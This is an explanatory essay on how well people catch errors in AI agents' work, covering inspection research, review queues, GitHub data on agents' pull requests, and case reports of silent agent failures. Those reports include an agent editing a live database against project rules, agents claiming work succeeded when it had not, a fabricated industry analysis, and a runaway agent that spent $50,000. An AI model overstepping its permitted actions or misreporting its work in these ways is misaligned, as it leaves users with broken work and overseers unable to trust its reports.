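Radiologists work too slowly for habitual key presses to explain their misses. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the women in the daily work had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the daily work.

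The radiologists missed fewer cases in the long session than in everyday work, where the cases arrived gradually. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from rarity alone, because the radiologists also knew in the long session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, since no real patient was at risk.

The rarity of errors could affect reviewers of agent work at least as strongly. In the experiments with agent output, half or more of the work was often wrong, and people caught roughly half of the errors. In the mammogram study, rarity cut the odds of catching a cancer by about two thirds, from 88:12 to 70:30. If it cut the odds of catching an agent's error by the same factor, a catch rate of 50% would fall to about 24%, and the expected latency in the nightly example would rise from 34 to 85 hours.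 The factor may be quite different for code or reports, but rarity would probably still lower the catch rate.

Reviewers can miss a rare kind of error even when they often find other kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often finds broken links in an agent's work may therefore still overlook a single invented payment.

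### A higher threshold for raising an alarm

An inspector may miss more errors because they have become worse at telling good work from bad, or because they demand stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing misses with false alarms. If the inspector has only started demanding stronger evidence, misses go up and false alarms go down.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed laboratory evidence from 62 comparisons in 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices. The review's average shift is probably too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which often means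 that weaker results went unpublished. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) also found a threshold shift among airport screeners.

The mammogram study doesn't fit this account perfectly. Its false alarm rate fell from 27% to 20% when cancers were rare. By the standard formulas, a threshold shift that produced this fall would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, well short of the observed 30%. The false alarm rates are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly. Wolfe's model of visual search allows for this because it has a second threshold for when to stop looking. Shorter reading times late in a batch also suggest less thorough searching.

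Reviewers of agent output could easily develop the same habit. After 50 acceptable outputs in a row, a reviewer can reasonably assume that the next odd-looking number has an innocent explanation, and will usually be right.

### Feedback and planted targets

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people's threshold for reporting a target rose more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing.

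This seems to contradict the Python experiment described earlier, in which people caught more silent defects after seeing their results. However, four of the six programs in that experiment were faulty, so participants learned from the feedback that errors were common. A reviewer who is told every morning that yesterday's approvals were all fine could come to expect errors to be rare.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that method, people got short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also led to more false alarms. A version for agent work, which nobody seems to have tried, could be a warm-up of ten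 outputs, five of them with planted errors, before the real batch.

Evidence on planting single targets in the normal flow of work is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did no better than a second reader. These results are compatible because the second study compared planted targets with an alternative that was already good. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback also works, but few employers would want to tell reviewers about mistakes they never made.

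### What a second inspector adds

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist examined the mammograms of 99,013 women without knowing the first one's decision. The first had found 616 cancers and the second added 82, an increase of 13.3%. The second reader also added 530 false alarms, between six and seven for every extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for every cancer the first reader found. A second inspector can add only what the first missed, so each additional find comes with more false alarms.

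This independence may explain why double reading helps in clinics even though pairs in Wolfe's laboratory, who searched together, did no better. Two people who review an overnight run should therefore probably write down their findings separately before they talk.

Additional inspectors can contribute more in office work, where a single inspector misses more. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% in groups of three. If their misses had been independent, three people would have found about 95% between them, because all three would have missed only 0.37³, or about 5%. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everyone, as in the comparison of AI reviewers described earlier.

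The spreadsheet result is perhaps a better guide to agent work than the mammograms, because the students had to follow formulas and work out what each one should have done. They still missed more than a third of the errors, even though finding errors was their only task.

### File position and size in code review

Code review is the closest of these tasks to checking an agent's pull request. Review tools commonly list changed files alphabetically, and Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied whether a file's position in the list affects how it is reviewed. They first analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after adjusting for factors such as the number of added lines.

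Comments are a poor measure of errors found, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They planted two unrelated defects in two files and swapped the position of those files for half of the 106 participants. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. At those odds, a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding the defect in the first file would have about a 26% chance of finding it in the last.

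With only two defects, the experiment can't show which kinds of errors are more likely to be missed in a late file. The effect is still much larger than any in the mammography studies, and it appeared within a single review. Perhaps participants read the last file less closely, or stopped looking once they had found something. Either way, alphabetical order is bad for an overnight run, because it can put a changed tax rule below twenty files of routine edits. The agent or the harness could sort the files by risk instead.

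The size of the change may also matter. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, examined about 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, and Cohen advised keeping each review to between 200 and 400 lines. However, nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and large changes may include more harmless lines, such as renamed variables. Cohen's company also sold the review software that Cisco used. The advice is sensible enough for agents, which can easily split their work into small pull requests, but the evidence for the exact limit is weak.

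### Which results carry over to agent work

Breast screening gives inspectors nearly every advantage, and a typical overnight batch shares only some of them.

| Feature | English breast screening | Overnight agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year | Often the person who gave the instruction |
| Items | Four standard images per woman | Code, text and figures of any length |
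| Pace | Readers set their own pace | Usually the same |
| Second inspector | Always | Sometimes, and often another AI model |
| News of missed errors | Centres review cancers that surface later | Only if someone traces an error back to the review |
| Items with something to find | About 1 in 100 | Unknown, and falling as agents improve |

Radiologists in screening and people who review agent runs both set their own pace. This is probably the main reason long sittings do so little harm in screening, and a reviewer who can stop at will need not worry much about a fixed time limit. But a radiologist asks the same question about every woman, whereas someone who checks a sales report, a database change and a customer email has to work out each time what an error would look like. The habit that makes radiologists faster may therefore have less chance to develop, and skipping through unfamiliar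 material is riskier.

Having two reviewers start at opposite ends of a batch also deserves another try. It could not help in the English trial because readers' performance hardly declined within a batch. In code review, a late position can cut the odds of detecting an error by more than half, so this method might catch errors that both reviewers would otherwise miss.

Agent outputs also differ from mammograms in that the parts of an overnight run often depend on each other, whereas one woman's images reveal nothing about the next woman's. This favours batch review, because a reviewer who reads the sales tables and the yearly total in one sitting can notice that they disagree. Someone who approves each table as it arrives may never see them together.

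## Review queues: waiting time, workload and practice

A review queue is the list of finished agent outputs waiting for a person to accept or reject them. Time in the queue adds to detection latency. The wait depends on how many outputs there are and when they arrive.

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each output. If an agent delivers one every 12 minutes during the day, the reviewer finishes each before the next arrives. Even if the outputs arrive at random moments at the same average rate, queueing theory gives an average of about 35 minutes from delivery to the end of the review. After an overnight run, however, everything is waiting at once. With N outputs that take m minutes each, the average output is finished after

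m(N + 1)/2 minutes

so doubling the night's output roughly doubles the average wait, even though the reviewer works just as fast.

### A night with 71 finished issues

*Ralph Wiggum Loops* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes three Claude Code agents that worked on a computer game for about nine hours. Each agent picked an issue (a written request for a feature or a fix), wrote a test and the code, merged the change into the game and deployed it. A script then started a fresh session for the next issue. The agents completed 71 issues, including new combat rules, rewritten dialogue and bug fixes.

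At ten minutes each, reviewing all 71 takes 11 hours 50 minutes. Ten minutes is a modest allowance for a whole feature, since participants in the Python experiment spent about that long on a single function when they fixed its silent defect. A reviewer who starts at 09:00 and takes no breaks finishes at 20:50, and the average output has been reviewed by 15:00, six hours after the start. If the agents had worked from 22:00 to 07:00, the average output would already have waited about six and a half hours by 09:00, so the queue nearly doubles the delay.

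The overnight work used 17% of the developer's weekly subscription allowance, and automated tests cost about $12 more. Producing another 71 outputs would cost little, but reviewing them would take another 12 hours.

In this case, any human review came after the changes were live, because the agents merged their own work. A follow-up to *Ralph Wiggum Loops*, published a day later, lists several errors that had passed the tests. One involved a cheat code, "1337h4xx0r", that unlocked a developer mode. An agent changed the input handling to use `parseInt`, which reads only the number at the start of a text, so the game read the code as menu choice 1337, and no test covered this case. The feature broke three times because none of the repairs addressed the conflict between the cheat code and the menu.

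Reviewers could see other errors only by comparing several changes. Two agents had written slightly different versions of the same helper function, and features were built on different assumptions about where the game stored the player's party. Grouping changes to the same part of the program in the queue would make such conflicts easier to see.

### Reviewing the most urgent work first

If every output takes equally long to review, changing the order affects which outputs wait longest but not the average wait. Suppose that 8 of the 71 changes affect code that many features share. In random order, the reviewer finishes these 8 after an average of six hours. If the reviewer takes them first, that average falls to 45 minutes, and the other 63 changes wait an average of 40 minutes longer.

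When review times differ, the best order ranks outputs by the expected harm prevented per minute of review. The reviewer multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do per hour and by the catch rate to get the harm prevented by finishing the review an hour earlier, then divides that by the review time. The table applies this rule to four invented outputs already in use at an online shop.

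| Output | Chance of error | Hourly loss if wrong | Catch rate | Review time | Hourly loss prevented per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prices | 5% | $200 | 0.8 | 5 min | $1.60 |
| Rewritten checkout code | 20% | $200 | 0.4 | 40 min | $0.40 |
| Product descriptions | 30% | $10 | 0.8 | 10 min | $0.24 |
| Internal report | 10% | $5 | 0.4 | 20 min | $0.01 |

The prices should come first because they take only five minutes to review, even though the checkout code has the largest expected loss. In the order shown, the errors the reviewer will catch cost an average of $15 before the reviews are finished. Starting with the checkout code raises this to $19, and reversing the list raises it to $30.

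To see why the rule works, take two neighbouring outputs, A and B, with hourly preventable losses h and review times t. Reviewing A first makes B wait for t(A), which costs h(B) × t(A). Reviewing B first costs h(A) × t(B). A should therefore come first if

h(A)/t(A) > h(B)/t(B)

Swapping neighbours until no swap helps puts the whole list in the best order. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule.

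The rule assumes harm accumulates at a constant rate. An output that tonight's run will build on should move up the queue, because the damage from an error in it can multiply. A payment the agent has proposed but not sent needs review before it goes out, whatever its place in the queue. If the reviewer is unlikely to recognise the error, an automatic test or a different reviewer would help more than an earlier review.

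The estimates can be crude. It is usually clear that checkout code matters more than an internal report, even if nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on either.

### When work arrives faster than people review it

A reviewer can complete 48 ten-minute reviews in an eight-hour day. If the agents finish 71 outputs every night, the backlog grows by 23 a day and reaches 115 after five days. A reviewer who always takes the oldest output first will, on average, reach the fifth night's outputs on the third working day after they arrive. The delay grows for as long as this routine continues.

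Reviewing the newest outputs first keeps the wait short for most of them, but the reviewer never gets to the rest. Ordering by harm at least means that the unreviewed outputs are the ones that seem least dangerous. But nobody then finds out whether they are harmless, so it makes sense to reserve a few reviews each day for outputs chosen at random from the bottom of the list.

Corrections add to the workload. If one review in five sends the work back to the agent and the new version needs another review, 71 outputs require about 89 reviews, or nearly 15 hours.

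Hurrying is a poor solution. To finish all 71 in eight hours, the reviewer can spend only 6.8 minutes on each, and the average review would happen about two hours sooner. By the latency formula, with daily rechecks, a fall in the catch rate from 0.40 to just under 0.39 would cancel this gain. Cutting the time per review by a third would probably lower the catch rate by more than that.

Limiting the night's work to what someone can review the next day is simpler. A person with two free hours can review 12 outputs at ten minutes each. Agents could use spare time to test those 12 more thoroughly instead of producing more. Smaller changes may also be easier to review, as the evidence on code review suggests, but only if the total amount of work stays the same.

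### How long agents' pull requests wait

Public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, show how long pull requests stay open. Several studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had written for projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users, a rough measure of popularity). The projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, while 6.9% were still open.

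The median time to a decision on a pull request was under one hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for the agent Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. The average for Codex was about 19 hours, so a minority of its pull requests waited far longer.

Waiting times have grown since those early records. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different set of projects. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. For pull requests by people, it rose from about five hours to eight.

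Most of the agents' pull requests evidently did not wait in a queue until morning. Some may have come from setups like the one with 71 issues, where an agent merges its own work within minutes. The times also combine waiting, reviewing and correcting, so a pull request merged after eight hours may have spent all but the last five minutes waiting.

### Why a merge says little about the review

Estimates of how often people look at agents' pull requests before merging vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev sample. Most of the rest had reviews only from AI tools, so people had reviewed about 16% of the total. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also uses AIDev but covers only closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars,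 and counts any human comment.

| Study | Agents' pull requests | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Projects with at least 100 stars | No human review | 84% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | Closed, projects with at least 500 stars | No human comment | 11% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | No human review | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, February 2026 | No human review | About 12% |

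The share depends heavily on the choice of projects, the period and what counts as a review. The fall in Agarwal and colleagues' data is encouraging because it brings the rate for agents' work close to the rate for people's work, about 14%. But in the average project, the person who submitted the work was the only person involved in reviewing 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. This person may know the task best, but may also have misunderstood it in the same way as the agent.

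Projects seem to choose which changes to review, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that they judge by perceived risk. Projects that merged some work without review did so 69% of the time for agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% for restructured code and 25% for bug fixes. A faulty test can let many later errors through, so changes to tests may deserve a higher place in the queue, even though they may seem harmless because users never see them.

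The number of comments is an unreliable sign of careful review too. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead reports more comments on average for four of the five agents it examined than for people, though the overall difference was negligible. A few long discussions can also raise an average while most pull requests receive few comments.

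Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests from agents and people within the same projects. Agents' pull requests received a review slightly more often (71% against 65%), but reviews by AI tools accounted for the difference. People helped review about 30% of the pull requests in each group. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check. The remaining comments included detailed criticism and brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

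A merge is therefore not evidence that anyone reviewed the work carefully. A developer can also read code without leaving any record on GitHub, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody looked. To measure detection latency, a team would need to record when someone opened each output, what they checked and whether anyone later found an error.

### How developers review agents' work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Before merging, the developers set limits for their agents and often planned the work with them, but they rarely watched an agent while it was running. They mainly reviewed the result afterwards.

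Some reviews were thorough. One developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." But many developers relied on four shortcuts to save time:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's explanation for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

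Each shortcut is weak against silent errors. Agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps, and the broken cheat code passed every test. Skimming works best on errors that look unusual, and a plausible wrong number does not. Even reading everything may not help in an unfamiliar area. One developer, who released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

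Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but AI checkers often miss the same errors.

The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to ignore the work in progress and check only the result. They also felt they had to reread the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. After a long overnight run, both the first reading and any rereading would take longer, so shortcuts would presumably be more tempting. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a practical response to having too much to check, which suggests that telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much unless the queue also gets shorter.

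### Short runs can still produce a long queue

Many organisations limit how far an agent can go before a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 60 deployed systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention. At roughly 13 seconds a step, the rate in the renamed-account run, ten steps take about two minutes.

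A short limit keeps an agent from building for hours on a wrong assumption, but doesn't guarantee prompt review. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work while nobody was waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that handles 200 requests a night in five steps each leaves 200 short outputs to review in the morning. Errors in such a batch probably spread less than in one long run, because the requests are mostly separate, but the last output still waits behind 199 others.

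The survey covers systems from 2025, and its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. Longer runs are probably more common now, but the results indicate that the nine-hour coding run was an unusual way to use an agent in business in 2025.

### Sending only the doubtful work to a person

A person can review only the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much review this requires. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. The procedure accepts answers above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a person.

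Let c be the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and r the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct answer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

ca + (1 − c)r

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, Sonnet 5 needed human review for 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601. If the same shares applied to the 71 outputs, a person would have to review 21 outputs at Sonnet 5's rate, taking 3.5 hours, or 28 at GPT-5.4's, taking 4 hours 40 minutes.

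These shares are higher than the formula alone requires. The researchers set each confidence level using half of the cases, with a safety margin of five percentage points. They then used the other half to test, with 95% confidence, whether reliability was above the target. GLM-5.2 needed human review of only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed the test because the estimate was too uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left no useful cutoff, so a person had to review every case.

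No person reviewed any cases in the study. Instead, the researchers assumed that r was 0.9. That assumption largely explains why every system needed review of more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. With the safety margin, a target of 85% requires an estimate of 90%, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated that r could fall to 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4 before each system missed the 76% target. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that both systems would narrowly miss the target if reviewers caught 40% of the wrong answers, and would meet it if they caught 50%. This assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and leave the right answers alone. Catch rates in the experiments described earlier fell on both sides of this threshold, so whether the arrangement works could depend on the quality of the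 review.

### A first review by AI

A second model can also select which outputs a person reviews. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had a model score its confidence in each output. They sent the low-scoring outputs to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, no person would see the errors the model missed.

Suppose that 7 of the 71 outputs contain an error, and that the AI reviewer flags four of them along with ten good ones. The person can review these 14 in 2 hours 20 minutes, and the average wait for a finished review falls from six hours to 75 minutes. Faulty outputs also make up 29% of this shorter queue instead of 10%, which may help the person notice the errors. But three faulty outputs remain among the 57 that the AI reviewer passed. A random sample of ten of those would include at least one faulty output about half the time,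 so it would take many nights to estimate how much the AI reviewer misses.

An AI reviewer can also start work before morning. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of their traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. OpenAI said that more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. That is the time until a case is sent to a person, who may need longer to open it and decide.

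With the same delay, a serious problem at 23:30 could reach a reviewer at about midnight instead of 09:00, if someone was on duty. But OpenAI's monitor checks for misbehaviour such as getting around restrictions. An agent that mistook tax-inclusive prices for prices without tax would probably not trigger it, so the mistake would stay in the queue until morning.

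## Case reports: errors that stayed hidden in deployed agents

A few developers have recorded how long errors stayed hidden in agents they use every day. The most detailed record, Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), covers a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The assistant has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, write digests and send them to Wu over WhatsApp and Discord.

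Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, and these kept passing during most of the incidents.

### The invented "platform crisis"

One incident began with a single malformed character and ended with a false industry analysis. The job behind it runs every night. A language model picks out noteworthy points from about 290 stored notes, and a second stage combines them into a digest. The error passed through five steps:

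1. A note contained a damaged character copied from a web page. The program that was writing the request to the model failed partway through, which cut the request short.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected this one with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed the message to the same output channel as the model's answers, so the script that collected the answers stored the error message as one of them.
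4. In the second stage, the model received error messages along with an instruction to find connections between fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
5. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". An empty digest would probably have raised suspicion the next morning, but a fluent one looks like any other. Wu's most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which took a single redirection in the script. If the digest had been required to link each claim to a note, there would presumably have been no note to link to for the crisis.

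Two other fabrications also began with text that the model should not have received in that form. In one, an automatic alert was in the chat history. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told Wu to change a security setting on the Mac. In the other, the model saw a list of research papers relevant to Wu's project and announced that the project had released a new version.

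### Fabrications and infrastructure faults

One of the four incidents that Wu classes as fabrications lasted for weeks, although Wu says they stayed hidden for hours to days. The fabrication came from a fallback script, not a model. When the model failed to produce a weekly review, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run normally.

Most of the other 18 incidents were faults that could occur in any automated system. The table shows some of them.

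| Fault | Duration | Why it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway, which passes messages in and out, stopped | 9 hours | Three separate alarms failed |
| The assistant's replies arrived empty | 13 hours | The agent had written notes into a file that the software treats as a control signal |
| An evening digest failed | 2 days | The alert gave no usable cause |
| A component ran without its filter | 5 days | Nobody read the log message about it |
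| A monitoring script stopped | 7 days | Nothing monitored the monitor |
| Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days | macOS had blocked access, which also misled the diagnostic tools |

Only the empty replies began with something the agent did. After finishing a task, it saved a "task complete" note under a filename that happened to have a special meaning.

During the gateway outage, a quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one. Another program logged the problem without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu's rule since then is that an alert must not depend on the component that has failed. An emergency alert also has to bypass the quiet-hours filter, or it will not reach anyone during an overnight failure.

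The backup failure probably went unnoticed for less than the full 60 days. Wu spent several weeks testing and rejecting six explanations for it, and elsewhere describes the episode as a 60-day investigation. For much of that time, the operator evidently knew that the backups were failing but not why. The evening digest case is similar, because an alert did arrive. Wu's definition of a silent failure includes errors that a person hears about but can't act on.

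The diagnosis took so long partly because macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An agent that investigates a problem overnight could make the same mistake, so its tools should report "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

Wu argues that an error lasts longer the further it is from anything that observes it, and that the complexity of the code matters little. This fits both the fabrications, which arrived in messages that someone read, and the backups, which tend to go unexamined until someone needs them. But Wu and an AI collaborator sorted the 22 incidents themselves, so this is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established pattern. The comparison may also make fabrications look easier to find than they are, because an invented analysis that the reader believes may never enter the record, while a broken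 backup will come to light when someone tries to restore a file.

### The 67 checks that tested nothing

Some of the checks were broken too. Wu keeps them in a configuration file, and a program runs the code in a particular field for each check. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for these checks and recorded them all as passes, because empty code can't fail.

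Wu discovered the problem by planting an error that a new check was supposed to catch, but the check raised no alarm. Rejecting any check that contained no code would have exposed all 67 such checks on their first run.

An earlier bug in the same system had a similar effect. The summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held when some checks had not worked. The morning report on an overnight run should therefore list the number of checks that passed, failed and did not run properly.

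### What the automatic checks could prevent

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and asked whether the existing checks could have prevented them. They could have fully prevented none of the 15 and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the problem was of a kind that nobody had thought to check for. Wu then judged whether the checks added after each incident would stop it from happening again, and concluded that they would in 13 of the 15 cases. (A case counted if the new checks scored at least half.)

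Both results are less striking than they look. The list of incidents contains only errors that got past the checks, because an error that is stopped early never becomes an incident. Nobody knows how many other errors the checks stopped. The 13 of 15 result is also unsurprising, because Wu and Claude had designed the new checks around the same incidents.

A harder test used 16 deliberate faults, ten that imitated known incidents and six that targeted suspected blind spots. The checks missed some at first but caught all 16 after Wu added more checks. Meanwhile, new forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate. This supports Wu's conclusion that automatic checks are good at stopping known errors from recurring but can't be relied on to find new kinds.

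A mistake can recur unnoticed if the first fix is too narrow. Wu fixed one script that was missing an import, the line that makes another piece of code available to it. Two days later, an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. Each script skipped its new validation step, and every test still passed. Wu reports that no mistake recurred once a scanner checked the whole codebase for it, though the study followed these mistakes for only a few weeks.

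### Who found the errors

A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the silent failures. Typical clues were a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. The 70% is an estimate, since Wu describes the shares as qualitative. Wu also warns that an unusually attentive operator may explain the figure.

The figure is also only the share of known errors that a person found. A catch rate would have to include errors that nobody has found. If another 22 errors are still hidden, people have found about 15 of 44, or roughly a third.

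Wu now spends 30 minutes a week looking at the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and reports that this still finds more problems than the automated checks. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. It has found faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own software, but it once wrongly flagged a complete text as cut off.

Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu supervised the work and published all 22 reports. Other people can use them to check the dates and counts, but not to find incidents that both Wu and Claude overlooked.

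### A concert feature that was dead for 48 hours

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a live music app built largely by AI agents. Once a minute, a program checks whether each concert's start time has arrived and, if so, switches the concert from "scheduled" to "live". This opens the chat and notifies people who plan to attend.

On 26 March 2026, a mismatch between text and time values in the code stopped the program from finding any concerts. The program raised no error and did nothing for 48 hours, missing two days of concerts. No test or alert covered the feature. A separate check for concerts still marked "scheduled" ten minutes after they were due to start would presumably have revealed the fault on the first evening.

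The feature had already failed silently on launch day because the server lacked time-zone data. By 3 April, Meiklejohn counted seven breakdowns in 13 days. Two of the underlying problems had existed for some time before they affected a concert:

- An agent had supposedly added coordinates for every venue, but 204 of 684 scheduled concerts still had none. The program skipped any concert without them.
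- Overlapping changes to the database had created 288 duplicate concerts over several weeks. On 3 April, a duplicate went live instead of the original, so people who had signed up got no notification.

An urgent repair can make it harder to tell whether the error is gone. On 2 April, Meiklejohn told Claude Code that a concert had started and the app had not reacted. The agent changed the concert's status directly in the live database, which the project's rules prohibited. The concert then appeared correctly, but Meiklejohn could no longer use it to test the repaired code. The same function broke three more times that night.

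The agent had to log its own incidents, and 13 of the 64 in the log were labeled as silent failures. A later post, *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026), reports 56 further incidents from two weeks of work. In 27 of them, the agent said that something worked and the user found that it didn't. The share was about half in each week, even though Meiklejohn added 52 automatic safeguards during that time.

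One of these failures was obvious to anyone who opened the page. An agent had redesigned the app's festival pages, and 543 tests passed and none failed. Meiklejohn merged the change, opened the site and saw a solid black rectangle where the main banner should have been. The cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. The error probably did not last long, because Meiklejohn looks at the product after every change, but after an overnight run it would have been live until morning.

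### An overnight run with the wrong setting

An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a silent error during an overnight run. The writer had an agent improve the training script for a small model on a rented computer. Each experiment trained the model for five minutes, and the agent kept a change only if it improved the result. By morning, the agent had run 40 experiments and kept nine changes.

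A linter (a program that checks and sometimes rewrites code) was changing one setting from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. The agent didn't notice because it checked the changes recorded in Git but not the file as it ran. Every experiment after a certain point used a value the agent had not chosen. The results still looked plausible, and the change caused no crashes.

The writer found the problem by reading the logs after experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and estimates the loss at about four hours of computing. That figure can only be rough, and it must include a good deal of time besides training, since training for all 40 experiments took only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking the file before each experiment would have taken three lines of code and could have caught the change almost at once.

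The same writer had earlier used agents to improve 15 Claude Code skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. The agents worked in parallel for less than an hour and rewrote 13 of the skills. Three of the rewrites had subtle regressions. In one, the agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because the skill didn't explain why it was there. In another, the new description was so precise that the skill no longer responded to vague or misspelled requests.

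The writer found all three during a manual review, before the skills went into use. The essay doesn't say how long this took, and the review may have missed others. If the writer had accepted the batch unread, the errors could have affected every later run that used those skills. Nothing would have crashed, because a skill that is never triggered produces no error message. Changes to an agent's own instructions therefore deserve careful review even when each is small.

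### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

Some failures happen too fast for frequent review, which seems the obvious remedy for errors that last for days. One such case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security specialists. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail based on that coverage.

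A financial company had an agent that corrected irregularities in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, spent about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

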